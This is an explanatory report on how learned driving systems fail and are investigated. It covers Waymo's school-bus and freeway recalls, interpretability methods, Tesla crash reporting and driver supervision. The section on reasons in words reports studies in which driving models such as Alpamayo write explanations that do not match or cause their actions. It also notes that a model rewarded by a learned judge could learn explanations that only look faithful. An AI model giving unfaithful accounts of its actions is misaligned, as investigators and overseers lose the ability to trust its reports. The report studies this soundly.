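An engineer could spot the problem in a network with two weights by reading them, but the network in a car may have 2 billion, and almost any of them can change slightly in each round of training. Developers can reduce the risk that a fix will harm other behavior by mixing the new examples with many old ones, and can rerun scenarios that the previous version handled well. Both precautions depend on whether someone has collected the right scenarios. Waymo's account of its loop includes simulator tests of each fix but gives no figures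 for how often a fix makes something else worse.

In the simulator project at Qualcomm, the new version was measurably worse at obeying traffic signs, but its overall success rate rose slightly. A team that looked only at the overall rate would have released it as an improvement.

### The school-bus fault

Under Texas law, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and remain stopped. The signals include flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly passed buses displaying these signals, in some cases after first stopping.

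Waymo explained one cause of the defect in its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

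This is a regression, because the cars had these features earlier without behaving this way. Retraining may not have caused it, since Waymo does not state whether the prediction method was a learned network, and two handwritten modules can interact badly in the same way. In the corrected version, the car no longer prioritises keeping out of a vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo does not state how engineers made this change, which they could have done with a written ranking or with training examples.

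The main events were these:

- 22 September 2025: A Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the defect. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).
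- 17 October: NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about the Atlanta incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened.
- 30 October: Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release.
- 5 to 17 November: Waymo installed the correction in stages until every affected car had it.
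- 1 December: Austin's school district published videos of the violations after issuing its 20th citation of the school year, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports.
- 10 December: Waymo filed the recall, 23 days after it had finished the repair.
- 12 and 14 January 2026: Waymo cars passed two more stopped school buses in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car on 12 January had stopped, and it drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. (NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA.)
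- 6 November 2026: NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the correction had worked.

### Did the correction work?

The recall may have covered only some of the causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025, whereas Austin's school district alone had issued 20 by the start of December. Waymo's explanation for the Atlanta incident, reported in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, had nothing to do with obstructing a bus: the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. A change of priorities wouldn't help when the signals are not visible to the car. The remote assistant's wrong answer in January is also a separate problem.

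Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, believed that by 17 November the updates had improved the cars "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The company's Safety Board had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses when it decided on the recall. Human driving is a low standard here. On 12 January, for example, five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed.

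The school district was less satisfied. In a letter that GovTech quotes, it called Waymo's updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". By 20 November, violations in Austin had averaged 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. At that rate, a few days without a violation can't show whether a repair has worked. If violations had continued at random at the same rate, the probability of a week without any would have been e^(−1.5), or 22 percent, and of two such weeks in a row about 5 percent.

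A year later, NHTSA said that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true. If most of the incidents fell between mid-November 2025 and March 2026, the first correction was inadequate and later changes may have done better. But a period without citations is weaker evidence than a period without violations, since someone has to record a violation before anyone can issue a citation. Waymo's first known case, on 22 September, didn't lead to a citation. Schools also close for the summer, so there are fewer buses for a car to pass.

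A useful measure would divide the violations by the number of times the cars encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to report that number for each car. It also asked for a description of every relevant change to the system since March 2020, with the reason for it and the versions before and after. Such a list would explain much of the behaviour of a system built on written rules. For a learned policy, it can show which round of training came before a fault, but an investigator would still have to test the two versions to learn what the training had changed.

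The number of vehicles differs between documents. NHTSA estimated 2,000 when it opened its investigation in October 2025. Waymo's recall in December covered 3,067, which the company counted from its own records of which cars could drive without a person and which software they had. The query of November 2026 covers 2,895, and The Straits Times does not explain why this is 172 fewer than the recall. One guess is that some of the recalled cars may have left service in the meantime.

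None of these figures measures how often the fault occurred. Waymo put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100 percent because they all had the same software. A worn brake part may fail in one car in a thousand, but a software fault is present in every car that runs the software, even if only a few ever meet the situation that triggers it.

### Into the construction zone

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*, 2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising and responding to closures.

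On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was in progress. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, said his car sped up among the construction signs and police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

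Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise the zone needs better perception of cones, signs and barriers, while one that recognises it but swerves in to avoid something else needs different priorities. The wording doesn't show how many of the seven cars had each fault, and Waymo doesn't attribute either fault to a learned part of the system.

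When Waymo first reported the defect to NHTSA, on 17 June, it did not yet list a software remedy. It stated instead that the cars were operating within the "latest scope of operation", which at that point excluded freeways. In an amended report dated 2 July, Waymo said it had updated all the cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Besides updating the driving software, Waymo changed how it identifies planned road works in advance and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter them.

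Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, according to the amended form, but Popa dates the return of freeway rides to late July. The company may have started without passengers, which would explain the gap.

The repair did not fix the problem. AutoSpies reports that Waymo's later recall lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. A day later, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The police were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car does this by weaving slowly across all the lanes to keep everyone behind it, often so that a crew can clear debris ahead. Drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually understand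 that they shouldn't overtake. Even one car that gets past endangers the crew, because they believe the road is empty.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways from 11 November. The DMV called the company's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that its cars had kept entering construction zones despite the earlier restriction and corrections. The order became public on 17 November, and by the next day Waymo had paused freeway trips in all its other markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed the two recalls that cover its 4,488 driverless vehicles, up from 3,871 in the June recall because they include the sixth generation of its driving system as well as the fifth. Waymo was still working on a software remedy for one of the two, which concerns closed freeway lanes, when it filed, and the cars stay off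 freeways until that remedy is ready.

### Shrinking the operating domain

Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November 2026, each time before it had a lasting software repair. It took similar interim measures for floods because, on faster roads, its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions a car that entered a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo told NHTSA that it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while engineers worked on a remedy. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026.

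Such a restriction works even if nobody yet understands the fault. A car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a freeway construction zone, whatever its network has learned. A restriction is also much easier to check than a retrained policy, because people only have to compare the cars' routes with a map. The company loses some business, but the loss is tolerable in this case. According to Popa, Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

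Deciding when to lift the restriction is harder. California's order remains in force until Waymo gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. But the order also prohibits driverless testing on the state's freeways, which would provide the most relevant evidence. Waymo can still use simulation, and the order as Popa describes it doesn't cover tests with a person at the wheel. In June, Waymo evidently thought it had enough evidence to return.

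Restrictions can also apply only at certain times of day. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, when school buses are running. That would have removed nearly all the danger to the children, but also about eight hours of service a day. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo had evidently not complied by 12 January, because the car that passed the school bus that day was on an Austin street at about 7:55 a.m.

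Waymo accepted tighter limits on driving on freeways and in floods but kept driving around school buses, relying on its software correction. The freeway fault risked high-speed collisions, and the company could stop using freeways without closing the rest of its service. Stopping during school travel hours would have been more disruptive, since people also travel to work then. The public record doesn't show how Waymo weighed these considerations.

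### The officer who disappeared from view

The other recall of November 2026 concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped on 8 May when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and, The Straits Times reports, finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

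The car had interpreted the officer's signal correctly but did not keep obeying it. The school-bus recall involved a similar defect, in which the car stopped correctly but left too early. Tests for such faults have to continue after the car stops, because a simulated scene or training example that ends with the car stationary in front of the officer would count as a success.

Waymo couldn't avoid this problem by restricting where its cars drove, as it had with freeways, because an officer may start directing traffic at any intersection after a crash, a power cut or a football match. Short of suspending the service, the company had to change the software, and its cars continued to carry passengers while it did so.

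Hogan lists situations the correction may not cover. For example, the person who waves a car through a red light might not be a police officer, or an officer might direct traffic onto a freeway, which Waymo cars have not been allowed to enter since November.

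## Explaining why a learned driving system acted as it did

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry dual carriageway. A van is parked on the hard shoulder ahead, and just beyond it the shadow of a footbridge falls across both lanes. The car brakes hard although its lane is empty, and a lorry hits it from behind. An engineer at the developer has to find out why the car braked.

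A learned controller has no written rule that engineers can look up, so they have to rely on methods that give only a partial explanation. They can map the pixels that influenced the decision, check what the system had detected, read its written explanation if it produces one, or rerun the situation with one thing changed.

### Maps of influential pixels

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) developed a mapping method for PilotNet, NVIDIA's early steering network. Five of PilotNet's layers scan the image for patterns and record how strongly each pattern appears at each place. Three more layers turn those records into a steering command.

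To make a map, a program averages the records in each scanning layer into a single grid. It enlarges the top grid to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this with the result down to the original image. Suppose a kerb and a cloud both score 0.8 in a lower layer, but in the layer above the kerb scores 0.9 and the cloud 0.1. The products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the kerb appears bright on the map and the cloud very faint.

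The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a road without lane markings, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed that PilotNet had never trained on one like it.

The maps could still misrepresent what PilotNet relies on, even though they are persuasive because they highlight sensible things for a driver to look at. The calculation uses only the scanning layers, so the map would look the same whatever the last three layers did with the patterns. Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested separately how the steering changed when they shifted parts of the image. They first cut out the highlighted regions with a margin of 30 pixels and shifted them sideways over a fixed background. Then they shifted the background and kept the highlighted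 regions in place. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the median steering command nearly as much as shifting the whole picture, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together controlled the steering in a typical image. It is weaker evidence about any single image, because individual images can differ from the median and because the 30-pixel margin means that whatever is next to a highlighted object also moves.

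PilotNet only steered, but engineers can make similar maps for a network that brakes. Suppose the map for the frame just before the car braked is bright over the van and the near edge of the shadow. The engineer has two places to investigate. She can't tell from the map whether the network treated the shadow as a solid object or used its edge to judge the distance to the van. She can't even tell whether the van made braking more or less likely.

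### Detected objects and predicted paths

Many driving networks also produce outputs that people can read, such as a list of objects and a predicted path for each. How much these outputs explain a system's actions depends on its design. Waymo's planner receives the object list, while Tesla's network can drive without one.

Suppose the list contains a pedestrian standing in the shadow, and the video shows nobody there. In a design like Waymo's, the engineer has probably found the fault, though the planner might have braked without the false pedestrian, since it also receives embeddings that nobody can read. In a design like Tesla's, the false pedestrian shows only that the layers shared by the detector and the driving output contained information that the detector classified as a person. The driving output may have used that information differently.

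*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) classifies objects by their effect on the car's driving, which an object list leaves out. An object is "active" if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is "dormant", because one step into the road within the next half-second would make them active. A car parked out of the way is a "distractor". All three can appear in the same list with equal confidence. If the engineer's list contains only the van, stationary and correctly placed, she still doesn't know which category it belonged to when the car braked.

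### Probing and editing internal features

Engineers can also examine the numbers inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) argue that readable outputs give clues about how a model represents a scene but little insight into its inner workings. They built a small planner that uses one camera and studied the internal state from which it produces candidate paths.

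A single number in such a state usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the state x as a combination of a few features at a time:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x, k)), x̂ = W₂z

The matrix W₁ calculates a strength for every feature. TopK keeps the k largest, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts both matrices until x̂, the state rebuilt from those few features, is close to the original.

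Features that tended to occur together formed four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The researchers recovered the car's route command from these groups alone with 98.3 percent accuracy, but this is not very impressive because the route command is one of the planner's inputs. In a more informative experiment, they ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with six combinations of route command and past motion. The image accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5 percent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds came from the route command and past motion alone. These proportions depend on the six combinations the researchers chose, but such a planner could plausibly brake because of how the car had just been moving.

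Gagvani and colleagues also edited images in pairs, for example by changing a traffic light or adding a stop sign, and found features that responded consistently to the edits. They then strengthened or weakened single features without changing the image, and the braking, curvature or sideways position of the planned path changed steadily. This is stronger evidence than a map because it shows that the feature affects the driving.

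If the engineer weakened one feature and the car no longer braked, she would know the braking depended on that feature. She would still have to work out what the feature represents from the images that activate it. A feature she labels "shadow" might respond to any dark horizontal edge. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which also applies sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving, tries to make features easier to interpret by keeping each one within the range of internal states that real data produce. Both methods would be harder to use on a production network, which has far more features to search and label.

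### Reasons in words

Models such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo write a short explanation before they output a path. Suppose the car in the example had written, "Slow down because the van is pulling out from the shoulder." A passenger might accept this, and so might an investigator who hadn't seen the video.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into two requirements. The planned path must depend on the meaning of the model's explanation, and the explanation must name things that affect the driving. A model can write plausible explanations without meeting either requirement. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs that produce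 the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text.

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA claims that it trained a driving model on explanations that link each decision to its causes, then used reinforcement learning to make the model's explanations consistent with its driving. Several research groups have since tested Alpamayo models that NVIDIA released, with mixed results.

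#### Do the words match the driving?

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) compared models' written explanations with their planned paths in recorded scenes of road closures, accidents, bad weather and other uncommon situations. A small language model extracted four steering and acceleration actions from each explanation, and the researchers checked whether the planned path contained them. Across ten models, all four actions matched in only 3 to 50 percent of scenarios. For Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths of the ten, they matched in 14 percent.

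Requiring all four actions to match is a strict test. For Alpamayo 2, individual actions matched 56 percent of the time. If the four matched independently at that rate, all of them would match in about 10 percent of scenarios (0.56⁴), so the low figure partly reflects how the researchers counted matches.

When text and path disagreed, the text was usually better. Wagner and colleagues had a simple motion model carry out the written actions, which improved the scores of eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, whose paths were better than their explanations. The researchers also hid the explanation from the part of each Alpamayo model that draws the path. The scores rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 and from 5.06 to 5.10 on a scale of 0 to 10, so these models evidently don't need their explanations to plan well.

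Manalu and colleagues ran a simpler comparison on scenes in which the model's text said the car would move left or right. AutoVLA, a research model, ended up on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test may misjudge small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still finish to the right of where it was heading. But the result gives an investigator little reason to trust the direction stated in an Alpamayo explanation.

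#### What happens when researchers change the words

Agreement alone can't show that the text influenced the path. Manalu and colleagues therefore rewrote each model's explanation, kept the images the same, and measured how far the path moved. Any rewording can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

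where D is the average distance between two paths. The table gives the results on 349 real driving events. The last row is the full change in the path, with nothing subtracted.

| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 (metres) | AutoVLA (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.005 | 0.667 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.098 | 0.440 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.112 |
| Negate the decision | 0.600 | 0.037 |
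| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.639 | 0.261 |
| Blank out the cameras | 3.28 | 2.58 |

Removing AutoVLA's text or replacing it with gibberish moved its path the most, and substituting text describing a different manoeuvre moved it less. The path therefore depended more on the presence of text than on its content, even though AutoVLA's text and path usually agreed about left and right. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's explanation made almost no difference to its path, but substituting a false one moved the path by about 0.6 metres. That was still only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

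In *VLADriveBench*, a project at Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road with a green light, they repeatedly replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with a sentence about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On another empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate, it finished the route every time. An explanation that mentions an imaginary obstacle can therefore be part of why a car stops.

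The same project shows why a match between a model's explanation and its driving is a poor test of whether the explanation influenced the driving. The text from ORION, another research model, matched its changes of speed better than Alpamayo's did. One of ORION's explanations shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words of that explanation into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and replacing them with the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres.

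These findings about Alpamayo 1.5 conflict less than they seem to. The model can plan without its text, but false text can still mislead it. The Uber tests also concerned speed, while the left-right comparison concerned steering. Alpamayo trained on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the CARLA simulator's unfamiliar images probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence than usual. An engineer who reads "the van is pulling out" can treat it as a possible cause of the car's action, but she has to test it.

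NVIDIA's original claim is harder to judge. Manalu and colleagues say the Alpamayo-R1 weights they tested were trained without reinforcement learning, so NVIDIA's paper may describe a different version. Nguyen and colleagues found that text had three to five times as much effect on version 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, as on Alpamayo-R1. They credit reinforcement learning for the difference, but version 1.5 also had more data and a stronger underlying model.

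#### Whether the words follow the scene

To test the second requirement, Manalu and colleagues erased the object given as the reason in a model's explanation, then ran the model again on the edited scene. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, but the path did not always match them. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same.

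Sensor faults can cause a more serious mismatch between the explanation and the driving. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the image altered Alpamayo-R1's driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its explanation stayed the same. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the same model's images in eight ways and treated any change in the explanation as an alarm. At least 79 percent of the alarms coincided with a path more than 5 metres off the original. Under severe noise, the alarm missed 37 percent of such deviations, because the explanation remained fluent and gave no sign of trouble while the path went wrong. The method also needs a clean copy of every image for comparison, which a car on the road doesn't have.

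A car can more easily compare its current text with its current path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this check for Alpamayo 1.5. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) instead rewards the model during training for faithful explanations as well as accurate paths. The reward comes from a learned judge, and another language model measures the result, so a model could learn to write explanations that both rate as faithful even when they aren't. A match between text and path would still leave the engineer with a problem in the footbridge case, where the car wrote "slow down" and slowed down but the van never moved.

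### Replaying the brake with one thing changed

A counterfactual replay tests possible causes directly. The engineer loads the software version that was in the car, feeds it the recorded sensor data, and checks that it brakes again. If it doesn't, her reconstruction is missing something, and she can't learn much from any later tests. Nguyen and colleagues made a similar check before their experiments. They replaced each model's own text with an identical copy and confirmed that the driving didn't change at all.

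She then erases the van and leaves everything else alone. Some networks choose partly at random among possible paths, so she runs each version 20 times. With invented numbers, the results might be:

- original recording: the car brakes in 19 of 20 runs
- van erased: 18 of 20
- van restored, shadow brightened to match the road: 1 of 20
- both removed: 1 of 20

In nearly every run, the car would not have braked without the shadow, and the van made little or no difference. The car's sentence about the van was therefore plausible and consistent with the braking, but wrong about the cause.

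The last version matters because the van and the shadow might each have been enough to make the system brake. If so, it would still brake when only one was removed, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that neither had mattered.

Editing can also introduce new cues. When Manalu and colleagues removed objects, they discarded images with leftover traces, such as the red glare of a removed vehicle's tail lights. They chose their editing program because five people rated its output highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5. But a picture that looks right to people may still contain traces that affect a network. As a control, the engineer could make the same kind of edit to an empty patch of road and check that the car still brakes.

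The recorded data are enough to explain why the car braked, because that requires only the network's first response. Finding out whether braking more gently would have prevented the crash requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the lorry driver reacts to the car. The answer then depends on how quickly the simulated lorry driver brakes, which somebody has to choose.

A successful replay shows that this shadow triggered this brake. To find out how common the fault is, she has to try other bridges and other times of day. The replay also doesn't show how the network learned this response. Perhaps many drivers in the training data slowed near footbridges because of speed cameras, and the network came to respond to the shadow instead, as with the dashboard light. She would need the training data to check that.

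### What outsiders can find out

Independent researchers could run these experiments on Alpamayo because NVIDIA released its weights. Someone investigating a crash of another company's car usually doesn't have access to its network, and the public record may contain very little about what the software did.

Two fatal American crashes resemble the footbridge example. On 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, where a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry. On 31 October, a pickup hit a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* relays findings by the website Electrek, which matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

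NHTSA's Standing General Order requires carmakers to report certain crashes, including fatal ones, if a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of impact. The Florida entry lists the system's status as "Verified Engaged", the car's movement before the crash as "Stopped" and its speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was inside the system's operating domain, claiming they were confidential business information. The public therefore can't tell whether the car was running Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, an older and separate product.

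The cause is also unclear. Electrek suggested phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that doesn't exist. TechRadar pointed out that the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, in which case the system may have stopped the cars on purpose. These explanations would require different repairs, and the published entries fit both.

Even a heavily redacted entry can change what people know about a crash. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. Police said the driver of the Tesla had lost control, and news coverage didn't mention driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's entry with NHTSA listed the system as "Verified Engaged". That gives investigators a reason to ask for the steering and pedal records, but it doesn't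 prove that the software steered the car off the road. A car at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres in the 30 seconds that the order allows for, and a driver can take over well within that distance.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further redacted entries in November. The Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance is also sealed, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

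Regulators can get more information than journalists can. A claim of business confidentiality normally keeps information from the public but not from the agency that receives it, so NHTSA may know which software the two stopped cars were running. The agency can also demand more information, as it did when it asked Waymo for every relevant software change since 2020. TechRadar reports that NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports crashes involving its Level 2 systems.

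Without the developer's help, an investigator can use video, witnesses and marks on the road to establish where a car stopped and whether anything was in front of it. She needs the car's records to find out whether the driver or the software applied the brakes, and its internal logs, if the car saved them, to find out what the software had detected. Testing whether the shadow of a bridge caused the stop requires the sensor recordings, the exact version of the network and a computer set up to run it. Usually only the developer has all three, so the investigator has to ask the company to replay the recordings, and she should specify which changes to test.

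## Supervising from the driver's seat

Customers using driver assistance and safety operators in test vehicles both watch a system that nearly always drives well, and they have to take over when it is about to make a mistake. When the car brakes, they have a few seconds to decide whether it should have, usually without an explanation, though investigators can take months to work out why a car braked.

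### Ironies of automation

Psychologists described the difficulty of this job long before cars could drive themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants in which computers ran the process and people stood by for emergencies. She argued that designers who distrust human operators automate everything they can and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part.

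Operators who only watch gradually lose the fine timing that manual control requires, but they usually have to take over when something is wrong and the process needs more skill than normal. They also need to know what has been happening. A driver who looks up from a phone has perhaps two seconds to find out. By contrast, Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.

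Attention is a separate problem. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a more recent review, describes this decline in attention as well documented. Plant managers sometimes tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

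She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most training for that person. As a hypothetical example, suppose a car's automated system makes one dangerous error in 100 hours and the driver fails to catch one error in 100. The car then crashes once in 10,000 hours. Suppose engineers improve the system until it makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, which is almost three years of use at an hour a day. If the driver has meanwhile become so inattentive that they miss one error in ten, the car still crashes once in 10,000 hours. With a smaller loss of attention, the improvement would still prevent some crashes, so its benefit depends on how much attention drivers actually lose.

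Bainbridge also wanted a reliable automatic response for any process that can fail within a few seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. Driver assistance often relies on a person to respond within those few seconds.

### Where drivers look

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied what drivers do when a car steers for them. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups over four weeks. The volunteers drove Volvos with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, they were much more likely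 to check a phone or eat with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as the weeks passed. Drivers in one group were distracted from the start, and were distracted for over 30 percent of the time they had the system on.

The trial had only 29 volunteers, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), so differences between the groups may be due to chance. But an earlier trial with the same system also found that attention declined with experience. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

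Distraction doesn't always lead to danger, since drivers may choose quiet stretches of road to eat. But even drivers who are still watching the road may watch it less well. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises experiments on hands-off driver assistance in which drivers looked around more widely, spent less time looking at the centre of the road and looked less often at places where danger was likely.

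These findings support Bainbridge's argument about attention. They provide less evidence about the loss of skill, because most owners still do some driving themselves. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports some evidence of a short-term effect. In its experiment, drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering swerved further around an obstacle and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along.

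### Taking over

Many laboratory studies of takeovers begin with a request, such as a chime, for the driver to take the wheel. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite earlier work in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 57 metres in the shorter time and 771 metres in the longer.

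A driver assistance system may fail without requesting that the driver take over. If it doesn't detect a motorcycle, it won't sound a chime for it. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) argues that silent failures are probably more common and more dangerous at Level 2 than failures with a warning.

Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads using 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers, each covering the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. They removed planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6 percent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off.

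The danger often increased after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of three seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

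Part of this is physics, because a car keeps closing on the one ahead until braking has removed the difference in speed. It doesn't show that drivers responded badly. But a driver who takes over at the last moment when the system could still have braked safely is already too late. The recordings also can't show how often drivers miss a failure altogether, because every recording contains a takeover.

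In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) staged silent failures in a driving simulator. Their 24 participants overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 kilometres per hour while the car helped to steer. In every assisted drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist that it had supposedly failed to detect, and the participant had to prevent the crash. In one mode, the driver and the system turned the wheel at the same time. In the other, even a light turn of the wheel gave the driver full control, and the system gradually took it back once the driver had let go for a second.

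The more the driver and the system pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Participants also disliked a wheel that resisted their corrections. A takeover is evidently harder if the driver has to overpower the system first. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary, since the participants were few, young and from one university. They had also told the participants to expect failures, and eight failures in eight short drives is a far higher rate than one in three years.

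### What a learned controller adds

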